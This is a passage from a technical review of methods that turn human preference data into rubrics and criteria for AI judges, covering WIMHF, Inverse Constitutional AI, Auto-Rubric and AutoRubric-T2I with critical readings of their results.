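On average, the features achieve about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this share ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

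These figures probably overstate how useful the method is as a source of criteria. The regression uses the numerical values of the features, including features whose names failed the fidelity test. A judge given only the names would have less information, and the AUC doesn't measure how well such a judge would do.

Annotators' written comments provide a check that doesn't depend on the regression. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and WIMHF doesn't use these explanations. GPT-5 compared 5,000 of them with the features active on the same pairs. It found that 60.4% matched at least one active feature, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The active features are clearly related to what annotators say they cared about. The standard for a match is generous, though, because GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so a feature for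 avoiding a topic counts as a match even if the annotator praised the topic.

Nearly 40% of the explanations matched none of the active features. For example, one annotator liked the clear structure of a plot outline, while the strongest feature on that pair concerned time management. This fits the earlier suggestion that human reasons contain information that labels alone don't reveal, but it doesn't prove it, since many explanations are brief and, as Wu's experiment showed, people can sincerely justify choices they never made.

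Movva and colleagues also asked three machine-learning researchers from outside the team to rate 47 predictive features. By the median rating, all 47 were clear enough to apply, and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

### Comparison with asking for reasons

The closest alternative to WIMHF is Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model with preference pairs and condenses the model's proposals into a short list. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method on five datasets and counted how many were statistically significant predictors of the labels, controlling for length. WIMHF had 43 out of 50 and Inverse Constitutional AI had 28. When they put both sets in the same regression, to test whether each feature added predictive information beyond the others, the counts were 34 and 21.

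WIMHF doesn't lead on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, both methods had eight significant features when tested separately, but in the joint regression all eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's features stayed significant and only four of WIMHF's did. The comparison also favors WIMHF, because its features enter the regression as finely graded numbers, while Inverse Constitutional AI's criteria enter as a language model's judgments of which output fits each criterion better.

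The lists differ in content more than the counts suggest. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to produce broad criteria, such as answering the question with specifics. It missed LMArena voters' preference for Markdown and for unsafe answers, and Community Alignment annotators' dislike of luxury recommendations. A model asked to explain a single choice may avoid suggesting that the annotator wanted unsafe content, or may fail to generate that explanation. WIMHF can find such a pattern because it doesn't need anyone to propose the pattern as a reason.

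### What annotators chose in seven datasets

For each dataset, the table shows the named features with the largest positive and negative changes in win rate, in percentage points. In the Reddit data, the outputs are forum comments written by people, and the labels come from other users' votes.

| Dataset | Largest increase | Largest decrease |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
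| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| HH-RLHF | No profanity; no usable harmful advice (+14 each) | Deflecting or sounding unsure; engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14 each) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
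| PKU-SafeRLHF | Long, reflective answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal answer (−34) |

Direct answers and structured formatting raise a response's win rate in almost every dataset, but other preferences reverse between datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini apply the same descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. An informal tone raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF and PRISM. Flippant jokes also raised it on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. If a developer pooled these datasets to derive a single criterion about tone, the criterion would average opposing preferences and describe none of the datasets well.

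Some of the names are still puzzling. On Reddit, a feature for concise advice has a change of +31 points, but one for long explanations or personal anecdotes has +29, and one for detailed answers of several sentences has −10. Each feature probably detects something more specific than its name describes.

Wedgwood and colleagues also used the method to compare human annotators with three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) on 27,734 pairs labelled by both groups. All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while the annotators leaned the other way. When an answer fulfilled a harmful request instead of refusing, the change in its win rate was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. Such differences show where a judge without a rubric is likely to depart from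 the human labels, and so where a derived criterion might have the most effect.

### Relabelling unsafe choices

Movva and colleagues found a strong result for refusals in LMArena, so they looked at the pairs behind it. In many pairs, one model had correctly refused a sexual or otherwise harmful request, and the voter had chosen the other model, which had complied.

They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where this feature was strongest, and trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The paper reports this increase of about 37 percentage points as a 37% safety gain. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original reward model was systematically choosing unsafe answers, and the new one was still wrong more than half the time. Accuracy on other subjects, including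 mathematics and following instructions, didn't change measurably.

The same reversal changed LMArena's rankings. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Voters seem to have wanted what they chose, so the original labels were probably not mistakes. Movva and colleagues overruled them because they judged the preference a bad one to train on, and that judgment can't come from a regression. Once someone suspects the problem, a language model can pick out refusals directly, without an autoencoder. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that simpler methods are often better than sparse autoencoders at detecting a known concept, and that the autoencoders are useful mainly for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

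### Correlation, prompts and correct answers

WIMHF finds qualities that correlate with annotators' choices, but Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of these qualities caused a choice. If formatted answers on LMArena also tend to come from better models, WIMHF will attribute some of the effect of the answers' content to Markdown. Controlling for length removes only one such confounder. A reward model trained on the same labels may still learn to favour Markdown, so the correlation is a useful warning even if Markdown didn't influence the annotators.

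The embeddings also leave out the prompt, so the features can't represent, for example, whether an answer obeys a length limit set by the user. Adding the prompt made little difference on average, raising AUC from 0.717 to at most 0.726. On HH-RLHF, however, AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674 when the embeddings captured how the prompt and answer interact.

More predictive features can be found, but they are harder to interpret. Wedgwood and colleagues trained a network on the judges' choices, using embeddings of both prompts and outputs, and reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the WIMHF method. At most six of the network's 32 features had names that passed a fidelity test, compared with 18 for WIMHF. The network used both the labels and the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompts contributed.

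Finally, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Annotators may judge answers to these questions by their correctness, which a text embedding is unlikely to encode. A wrong proof and a right one can use nearly the same words, so their embeddings may hardly differ.

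## Reducing many explanations to a short rubric

WIMHF looks for 32 features, so its list of criteria is short from the start. Asking a model to explain each pair separately produces a much longer list, since five explanations for each of 200 pairs make a thousand candidate criteria. Many will express the same idea in different words, and others will fit only the pair they came from. Few people would read such a list, and most judges would struggle to follow it. Shortening it means deciding which candidates duplicate each other and which of the rest to keep.

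### Inverse Constitutional AI step by step

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which Findeis and colleagues published in 2024 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, has five steps.

1. Generate. A model sees one labelled pair at a time and proposes criteria of at most ten words each. Findeis and colleagues use two prompts. In one, they tell the model that the annotator was picking out bad outputs, which yields criteria such as preferring redundant answers.
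2. Cluster. An algorithm called k-means sorts the criteria's embeddings into a fixed number of groups, so that each one is in the group whose average it is closest to.
3. Remove duplicates. The method keeps one criterion from each group, chosen at random.
4. Vote. The model sees each pair again, without the label, and decides for every remaining criterion whether it favours output A, output B or neither.
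5. Filter. The method drops criteria that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs and those that don't help to recover the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

A judge then uses the finished list to choose between outputs.

### Known rules and reversed labels

To test ICAI on data with known rules, Findeis and colleagues built three synthetic datasets. Each had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. One dataset used arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In another, the labels favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels. They also tested ICAI on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labeled by four annotators, with both the original and the reversed labels. The table gives the percentage of labels that the judge matched, averaged over six runs.

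| Labels | Judge | No criteria | Derived criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 92.2 |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0 | 84.4 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6 | 68.5 |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9 | 66.4 |

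The synthetic results come from the same 30 pairs used to produce the criteria, so they don't show whether the criteria would work on other data. All ten pairs about truthfulness concerned which city is the capital of the US. The best list for the reversed labels included both a preference for inaccurate information and a preference for incorrect details about the US capital, and the two fit the data equally well.

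The paper probably states one of its arbitrary rules backwards. It gives the rule as preferring green to blue, but the list that recovered 29 of the 30 labels favours blue, and it couldn't have scored that high if the ten colour labels favoured green.

For AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o to derive criteria from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. On the original labels, the criteria had little room to help because the judge models already agreed with most of the annotators' preferences, and GPT-4o's agreement fell by four points. The reversed labels are a better test of whether the criteria contain any information. GPT-4o's agreement with them rose by almost 40 points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's barely changed with the same criteria.

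However, the list may not have contained much information. Reversing all of GPT-4o's unaided verdicts would have matched 72.3% of the reversed labels, more than the 66.4% it matched with the list. A single criterion, "choose the worse answer", might have done as well as the five derived ones.

These judges date from 2024, but newer ones haven't done much better. When Clifford and colleagues reran ICAI on AlpacaEval in 2026, GPT-5.4-mini matched 66.4% of the original labels on new pairs and GPT-4o matched 64.1%.

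Findeis and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Choosing criteria at random instead of voting and filtering lowered results by 23 to 53 points, depending on the dataset. Leaving duplicates in changed results by −7 to +4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Removing duplicates therefore seems to help human readers more than it helps the judge.

### More general criteria

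ICAI's later steps choose among the candidate criteria without rewriting them, so the method depends heavily on the first step. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many candidates applied only to the pair they came from. One rewarded engagement with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. If ICAI randomly picks such a criterion from its cluster, it displaces better ones.

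They changed the prompt to ask for more general criteria and kept the criterion closest to the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. In a further version, they grouped the pairs before writing any criteria. Like WIMHF, this version subtracts one output's embedding from the other's. It then clusters the differences in content, style and sentiment, and shows the model three similar pairs at once.

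The gains varied by dataset. On UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings, agreement with the labels rose from 71.2% with the original ICAI to 73.8% with the two changes and 76.2% with grouped pairs. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, all three versions scored between 60.5% and 60.8%. A list of irrelevant criteria, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% there, so the derived criteria added only about four points. The paper doesn't name the judge model.

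A simpler change worked at least as well on UltraFeedback. When Henneking and Beger added the two outputs' ratings to the prompt of their first version, agreement rose to 76.8%.

### Coverage, accuracy and what to keep

If a criterion favours the chosen output on *r* of *N* pairs and the rejected output on *w*, its coverage is (r + w) / N and its accuracy is r / (r + w). ICAI's ranking score combines the two:

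r − w = N × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A criterion that is right half the time scores zero however often it applies.

The following example has ten pairs and three criteria. In pairs 8 and 9, the user set a word limit and the annotator chose the answer that kept to it.

| Criterion | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy | r − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more detail | pairs 1–7 | pairs 8–10 | 100% | 70% | +4 |
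| Is more thorough | pairs 1–6 | pairs 8–10 | 90% | 67% | +3 |
| Keeps to the user's word limit | pairs 8–9 | none | 20% | 100% | +2 |

"Thorough" is nearly a duplicate of "detail". If the rubric has room for two criteria, the choice depends on the selection rule.

| Selection rule | Criteria kept |
|---|---|
| Highest coverage | Detail, thorough |
| Highest r − w | Detail, thorough |
| Highest accuracy | Word limit, detail |
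| One per cluster | Word limit, and either detail or thorough |
| Best majority vote, adding one at a time | Detail, word limit |

The last rule, which Clifford and colleagues use, starts with the best single criterion and then adds whichever one most improves the majority vote. "Detail" alone gets seven pairs right. Adding "thorough" corrects none of the errors. Adding "word limit" instead turns the errors on pairs 8 and 9 into ties, which raises the total to eight if each tie counts as half right. But with all three criteria, the two broad ones outvote "word limit" and the total falls back to seven.

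Real criteria show the same trade-off. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini vote on two possible biases, toward overly long answers and toward numbered lists. On AlpacaEval, the length criterion had 80% coverage and 52% accuracy, while the list criterion had 12% coverage and 73% accuracy. The list criterion had the higher r − w, about 37 to 23. On PRISM, the length criterion applied to nearly every pair with 58% accuracy, and it had the higher r − w, about 1,120 to 570.

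Accuracy is unreliable at low coverage, even though it looks like the best guide in the example. A criterion that is no better than a coin flip and applies to only two pairs has a one in four chance of being right on both. Among 100 such criteria, about 25 would have perfect accuracy.

When Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI with DeepSeek V3.1 on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected criteria applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs. Average accuracy was 88% on those pairs and 59% on new ones. ICAI's usual 10% cut-off would have removed most of these criteria.

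Clifford and colleagues also compared selection by majority vote with selection by r − w, averaging over several models and datasets. With a majority vote of the selected criteria as the prediction, selection by majority vote matched more of the training labels than selection by r − w (70.5% against 66.8%) but slightly fewer of the new ones (61.5% against 62.7%). Its main advantage is again for people reading the rubric, because its lists were less repetitive.

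### Choosing criteria that differ in meaning

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method for text that is separate from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*. The method has Qwen3-32B write criteria for each pair, applies a label-recovery filter, and revises failed criteria up to ten times. After every ten pairs, it adds the new criteria to a pool and selects a subset that covers as many different ideas as possible, without counting votes.

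They measure this variety with the coding rate. The embedding of a criterion can be pictured as an arrow. Arrows that point in nearly the same direction enclose little space, while arrows that point in different directions enclose more. The coding rate measures this space:

C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²n) )

Here *E* is a matrix whose columns are the criteria's embeddings, *n* is the number of criteria, and *I* is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, measures volume. The tolerance ε sets how finely the measure distinguishes between embeddings, and Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5.

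With natural logarithms and vectors of length one, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a second criterion leaves the rate at 0.80 if it is an exact copy, raises it to 0.88 if it is a close paraphrase (cosine similarity 0.9), and raises it to 1.10 if it is unrelated (at a right angle to the first). Adding a copy of either criterion to a set of two unrelated ones lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria.

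The method repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the coding rate most. It stops once two batches in a row add almost nothing. On pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. A model then organised these into five themes, such as factual accuracy and clear structure, each with a few specific checks.

This selection step doesn't use the labels. Each criterion has recovered the label of its own pair but has not been tested on other pairs before selection. The hot-sauce criterion would do well here, because its embedding would differ from all the others. A high coding rate therefore means that the criteria are varied, but not necessarily useful.

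Selecting criteria for variety still seems to help. With Qwen3-32B as the judge on RewardBench 2, the test for reward models, accuracy was 75.6% without a rubric, 79.1% with randomly selected criteria and 82.3% with criteria selected by coding rate. Random selection achieved about half of the gain from coding-rate selection.

### Seventy pairs against 26 million

Xie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2 with a rubric derived from 70 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. Qwen3-8B's results with other instructions help to interpret that figure.

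| Instructions for Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 74.4% |
| Hand-written prompt adapted from MT-Bench | 73.4% |
| Hand-written prompt adapted from Arena-Hard | 78.9% |
| ICAI criteria | 79.7% |
| Auto-Rubric, from 70 pairs | 80.9% |

The judge could do most of the task without the rubric. The 70 pairs account for at most 6.5 points of its score, and one hand-written prompt gained 4.6 of those points without any preference labels. That prompt also beat the reward model, and on another benchmark, JudgeBench, it beat the derived rubric by 78.6% to 75.7%.

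The judge also used more computing time. It reasoned in text before each verdict, and its RewardBench 2 score is based on a majority of ten verdicts, whereas a reward model of this kind gives its score in a single pass. And Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, wrote the judge's rubric.

Scores depend heavily on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8% without a rubric and 45.4% with the one from HelpSteer3. A Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5%, so training on preference pairs helped this model far more than the rubric did. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 86.7% without the rubric and 86.9% with it.

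The gain for Qwen3-8B is real, since five runs with different samples of pairs gave very similar scores. The experiment shows that a short rubric can help a capable judge use what it learned in training, but not that 70 pairs contain as much information about human preferences as 26 million.

### Deciding which criteria are duplicates

ICAI and Auto-Rubric compare criteria by their wording, which can be misleading. "Is more detailed" and "is more concise" are opposites, but their embeddings may well be close because both concern length. If k-means puts them in one cluster, ICAI discards one of them at random before any vote to determine which was right.

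Using a language model to find duplicates isn't clearly better. *Rubricon* (2026) tried combining several such checks. When it removed every criterion that any check flagged, it lost distinct criteria, but when it removed only those that all the checks flagged, duplicates remained.

Another option is to compare how criteria apply to the same examples. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), five instances of a model each proposed a criterion called "clarity". When the researchers compared scores on 4,210 pieces of feedback, four of the five behaved like criteria for actionability, and the fifth formed its own cluster. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious patterns in text classifiers, merges two patterns only if they have similar descriptions and apply to many of the same examples. In the ten-pair example, "detail" and "thorough" overlap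 on nine pairs, while "detail" and "word limit" overlap on two.

For preference criteria, the votes would also have to agree in direction. ICAI collects the votes needed for this comparison only after removing the supposed duplicates. Collecting them first would be more reliable, but it would take more votes because every candidate would need one on every pair.

Near-duplicates may also be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from several roles and removes only those with identical wording, on the grounds that a criterion several roles propose may be important. But a model may also repeat a criterion because it is easy to write. A model can call almost any long answer "detailed", so that criterion would recur even if annotators cared more about something else.

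### Rare criteria and missing conditions

Short lists tend to lose criteria that matter in only a few cases. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured this loss for the review of company documents before a merger or acquisition. For each of four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol generated between 336 and 478 criteria from the documents. Together, these matched 87.6% of the criteria in rubrics written by senior professionals. When the researchers kept only the 60 criteria that most resembled the others, coverage fell to 34.9%. When they used the professionals' rubrics to choose the 60, coverage stayed at 87.6%.

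Nobody could make that second selection in practice, but it shows that the missing criteria were in the pool and could fit in 60 places. The study used documents instead of preference pairs, and the same model decided which criteria matched. The study's selection rule also favours similarity, whereas the coding rate favours diversity, so the loss from Auto-Rubric's selection could be quite different.

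ICAI's 10% cut-off has a more predictable drawback, which is that it removes criteria that apply to few pairs, even accurate ones. In PRISM, with GPT-4o-mini voting, a criterion favouring divisive political statements applied to 6.6% of the pairs and was right on 39% of them. The opposite criterion, avoiding such statements, would presumably be about 61% accurate over nearly 500 pairs. That is far too many pairs for luck to explain the result, but the cut-off would still remove the criterion. Findeis and colleagues warn that a dataset may have harmful biases even if the list of criteria shows none.

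The criteria in Auto-Rubric's finished rubric also tend to be broad. Its five themes each apply to between 72% and 98% of held-out pairs, with accuracies from 59% to 68%. All five are more like "detail" than "word limit" in the ten-pair example.

Compression can also remove the conditions under which a criterion applies. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging preferences between pieces of code, uses a prompt that classes a new criterion as redundant if it only narrows or broadens the context of an existing one. Whichever came second of "more detail" and "more detail when the user asks for a tutorial" would be dropped. Henneking and Beger note that their method can't extract criteria that depend on the request, although annotators want long answers to some requests, such as coding tasks, and short answers to others.

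Adding a condition can improve a criterion considerably. In the ten-pair example, changing "gives more detail" to "gives more detail, unless the user sets a word limit" would exclude pairs 8 and 9. The criterion's coverage would be 80%, its accuracy 88% and its r − w score +6, which is higher than the score of any of the original three criteria. But nothing in pair 1 would lead a model to mention word limits, because the user didn't set one. The model can find the exception only if it is also shown pairs on which "more detail" fails. ICAI+, a refined version of ICAI by Clifford and colleagues, shows the model such pairs, and many of the criteria it produces contain an "unless" or an "except when".

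## Writing new criteria from the pairs a rubric gets wrong

Kao and colleagues' method, AutoRubric-T2I (text-to-image), improves rubrics for images by repeatedly showing a VLM misranked pairs and adding the criteria it writes in response. Despite the similar name, it is separate from both Auto-Rubric and *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.

### How the rubric scores an image

The judge looks at one image at a time, together with the prompt and a single criterion, and answers "Yes" or "No". The image's score on that criterion is the probability the judge gives to "Yes". If the criterion mentions something the prompt didn't ask for, the instructions tell the judge to answer "Yes". Two landscapes should therefore both score close to 1 on a criterion about hands, so that criterion should have almost no effect on which one wins.

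The image's reward is a weighted sum of its scores:

r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_N s_N(x, y)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the image, *s* a score and *w* a weight. The reward replaces the hidden score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The example below again uses the rubric whose only criteria are attractive lighting and sharp detail, and an annotator who chose the chef's hat picture without the uninvited person. The numbers are invented.

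| Criterion | Weight | Chosen image | Rejected image | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighting is attractive | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| Fine details are sharp | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| No people appear unless the prompt asks for them | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | +1.02 |

With only the first two criteria, the rubric misranks the pair. The chosen image scores 0.60 below the other, and the formula gives a 35% probability that the annotator would choose it. Adding the third criterion puts the chosen image 0.42 ahead and raises the probability to 60%. Any weight above about 0.71 on the third criterion would have corrected this pair, but the weight has to suit all the other pairs too, and refitting would also change the first two weights.

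### Fitting the weights

For each pair *i*, let z be 1 if the annotator preferred image A and −1 if the annotator preferred image B. Let Δ be image A's score on criterion *j* minus image B's. The method chooses the weights that minimise

λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| − Σᵢ log σ( zᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Δᵢⱼ )

The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign before the second sum. Minimising that version would favour weights that contradict the labels, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

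The second sum is the usual training penalty for a reward model. The first, an L1 penalty, adds λ for every unit of weight. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the second sum faster than it increases the first. A near-duplicate of another criterion therefore tends to get no weight, because the other criterion already corrects most of the pairs that it could correct. Auto-Rubric's coding rate also removes duplicates, but without using the labels.

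The condition for a positive weight is

Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ Δᵢⱼ > λ

where pᵢ is the probability that the rest of the rubric gives to the annotator's actual choice. Misranked pairs count most, since their pᵢ is below 0.5. In Kao and colleagues' settings λ is 1, and each pair adds less than 1 to the sum. A criterion that separates the images in only one pair can never get a weight, but one that separates them in two pairs can, if the rubric misranks both. ICAI's 10% cut-off would require 26 of the 256 pairs that Kao and colleagues use. The regression is thus much kinder to rare criteria.

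It also lets useless criteria through. Suppose a criterion is unrelated to the labels, and the two images' scores on it typically differ by 0.3 in a random direction. If no other criterion has a weight yet, the sum has a standard deviation of 2.4 over 256 pairs, so about a third of such criteria would exceed 1 by chance. To limit the damage, the method then keeps at most the 20 criteria with the largest positive weights and checks each round's rubric on separate validation pairs.

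### The loop

1. Gemini-3-Flash looks at 256 labelled pairs, explains why each chosen image won, and turns the explanations into criteria. The prompts adapt those of AutoRule, Wang and Xiong's method for text.
2. The judge scores both images of every pair on every criterion, and the regression sets the weights.
3. The method sorts the misranked pairs into three groups and draws 16 of them.
4. For each of the 16, Gemini-3-Flash gets the prompt, both images, the current rubric and the label, and diagnoses what the rubric missed.
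5. A separate call turns each diagnosis into new criteria. These join the criteria that kept a weight, and the loop returns to step 2.

Each of the three groups contains a different kind of error. In one, the two rewards are nearly equal, which suggests that the images differ subtly. In another, the rubric gives the rejected image a much higher reward, so it may lack a whole dimension. In the third, both images get high rewards, and only a finer criterion could distinguish them.

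After ten rounds, the method returns the rubric with the best validation accuracy. For the two Qwen judges, the published rubrics come from round 3 for HPDv3 and round 6 for Pick-a-Pic, so later rounds did not improve validation accuracy.

The sorting may matter less than the paper suggests. According to the paper's text, early rounds concentrate on confident errors, but under its listed settings, 60% of the early pairs come from the near-ties and 40% from the confident errors. None of the pairs in the first three rounds come from the high-reward group. If those settings are right, that group contributed nothing to the HPDv3 rubrics.

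Kao and colleagues did not choose the 256 starting pairs at random either. They used an existing reward model to estimate how clearly one image beats the other, and favoured pairs with large margins and varied prompts. This probably avoids many mistaken labels, but it also lets the reward model's scores influence the rubric. The count of 256 excludes the labels used to train that model.

### Results with three judges

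The main test uses the 1,000 text-to-image pairs in MMRB2, the benchmark from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025). Hu and colleagues first removed pairs on which nine judge models almost all agreed, so the remaining pairs are hard for models. They then had three annotators compare each pair, and discarded pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner. The annotators agree on 95.3% of the comparisons that remain.

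The table gives the percentage of human labels that each judge matched. The last two columns show rubrics derived from HPDv3 and from Pick-a-Pic.

| Judge | Single images, no rubric | The same, ties count half | Two images compared | HPDv3 rubric | Pick-a-Pic rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22.4 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 36.6 | 62.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 71.4 |

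The jump from 26.5% to 62.5% is mostly due to ties. The lower figure counts every tie as an error, and the gap between the first two columns implies that Qwen3-VL-8B gave both images the same score in 63% of pairs. When its scores differed, it was right about 72% of the time. The rubric almost never produces a tie because its score is a weighted sum of 20 probabilities. If each tie counts as half right, the rubric improves accuracy by 4.5 points. Its accuracy is 3.1 points higher than that of showing the judge both images at once.

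Even when comparing two images, the baseline judges may have had a rubric. The figures for the two Qwen judges are identical to those of Hu and colleagues, who gave their judges detailed hand-written criteria. If Kao and colleagues took the figures from there, the derived rubric beat a hand-written one, which is a more interesting result than beating no rubric.

The best rubric adds only 0.6 points for Gemini-3-Flash on MMRB2. With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so this is not evidence of a gain. Gemini also wrote the criteria for all three judges, so the smaller models may have benefited partly from using criteria written by a stronger model. However, Gemini's own accuracy also rose on HPDv3's own test pairs, from 65.6% to 70.0%.

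The loop also doesn't clearly beat a simpler method. *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, which uses no regression, brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 62.7% on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs. That is close to the loop's result, but the two papers' set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough. When Kao and colleagues adapted Auto-Rubric to images, its rubrics scored 57.5% and 57.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B, about five points below their own rubrics. This suggests that selecting criteria by the labels works better than selecting them for variety.

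A rubric from 256 pairs can score lower than a reward model. On the HPDv3 test set, the reward model HPSv3 reached 74.0%, while Qwen3-VL-8B with a rubric from the same dataset reached 63.9%. On MMRB2, however, Qwen3-VL-8B with the rubric scored higher, at 62.5% compared with 59.4% for HPSv3.

Part of what the method learns is also specific to one dataset's images or annotators. On both HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic, each of the three judges did better with a rubric from the same dataset than with one from the other dataset, by 1.3 to 3.2 points. The test sets contain 34,344 and 12,864 pairs respectively, too many for sampling error to explain the differences.

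### What each part adds

Kao and colleagues started from AutoRule's criteria with equal weights and added one part at a time, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge.

| Version | HPDv3 rubric on HPDv3 | HPDv3 rubric on MMRB2 | Pick-a-Pic rubric on Pick-a-Pic | Pick-a-Pic rubric on MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRule | 62.8 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| + L1 regression, negative weights allowed | 62.5 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 56.8 |
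| + positive weights only | 63.4 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 58.2 |
| + further rounds with random pairs | 63.1 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| + misranked pairs instead of random ones | 63.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 61.0 |
| + selected starting pairs | 63.9 | 62.5 | 63.2 | 62.4 |

Comparing random pairs with misranked pairs directly tests the method's central idea. Misranked pairs give better results in all four columns, by 0.4 to 1.6 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the effect is small, and selecting the starting pairs adds about as much. On HPDv3, the whole method scores 1.1 points higher than AutoRule.

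Regression changes almost nothing until the method also drops criteria with negative weights. Kao and colleagues point out that a negative weight is hard to interpret, because satisfying the criterion lowers the reward. There may also be a statistical reason to drop these criteria. Gemini wrote each criterion to describe something good about a chosen image, so a negative weight is more likely than a positive one to reflect chance.

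### A missing criterion, a wrong label or one person's taste

The diagnosis prompt starts with a warning that the current criteria may be too generic or too lenient. Next, it identifies the preferred image and includes questions about why that image is better and where the rubric falls short. It has no option for answering that the label may be wrong. The call that extracts criteria can return an empty list, but only if the diagnosis contains nothing that looks like a rule.

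Suppose the rubric already penalises people the prompt didn't ask for, and an annotator picks the chef's hat picture with the person in it. The choice could reflect a common preference, a wrong click or one person's fondness for portraits. Gemini receives the same images and label in each case, and might write that a good image has a human focus.

Some criteria in the published rubrics look like products of this process. One, derived from HPDv3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, puts atmosphere and composition ahead of correct text or object counts when the image looks much better overall, and has a weight of 0.76. A criterion against leaving out requested objects for the sake of an attractive scene has a weight of 0.02. The first may describe what HPDv3's annotators wanted, or it may justify choices they made without regard to the prompt. A criterion in a Pick-a-Pic rubric, with a weight of 1.07, favours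 a gallery or home as a background over a plain studio. That preference is hard to defend as a general standard of quality.

A large weight doesn't show that a criterion's wording is right either. In the same Pick-a-Pic rubric, for Qwen3-VL-32B, the second-highest weight goes to a criterion about refraction and thickness in glass sculptures. The judge should answer "Yes" for any prompt without a glass sculpture, so the criterion should rarely distinguish the two images in a pair. Either several of the 256 pairs show glass sculptures, or the judge's probabilities also vary on other images and the regression is using that variation to capture something the wording doesn't describe.

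Bad labels are more common among the pairs a rubric misranks than in the full dataset. Say 10% of labels go against what most people would choose, and the rubric agrees with the majority preference on 75% of pairs, whether or not the label is bad. It then misranks 30% of the pairs, and a quarter of those have bad labels. If its agreement with the majority rises to 90%, it misranks 18%, and half of those have bad labels. The remaining errors therefore become less useful for writing new criteria as the rubric improves.

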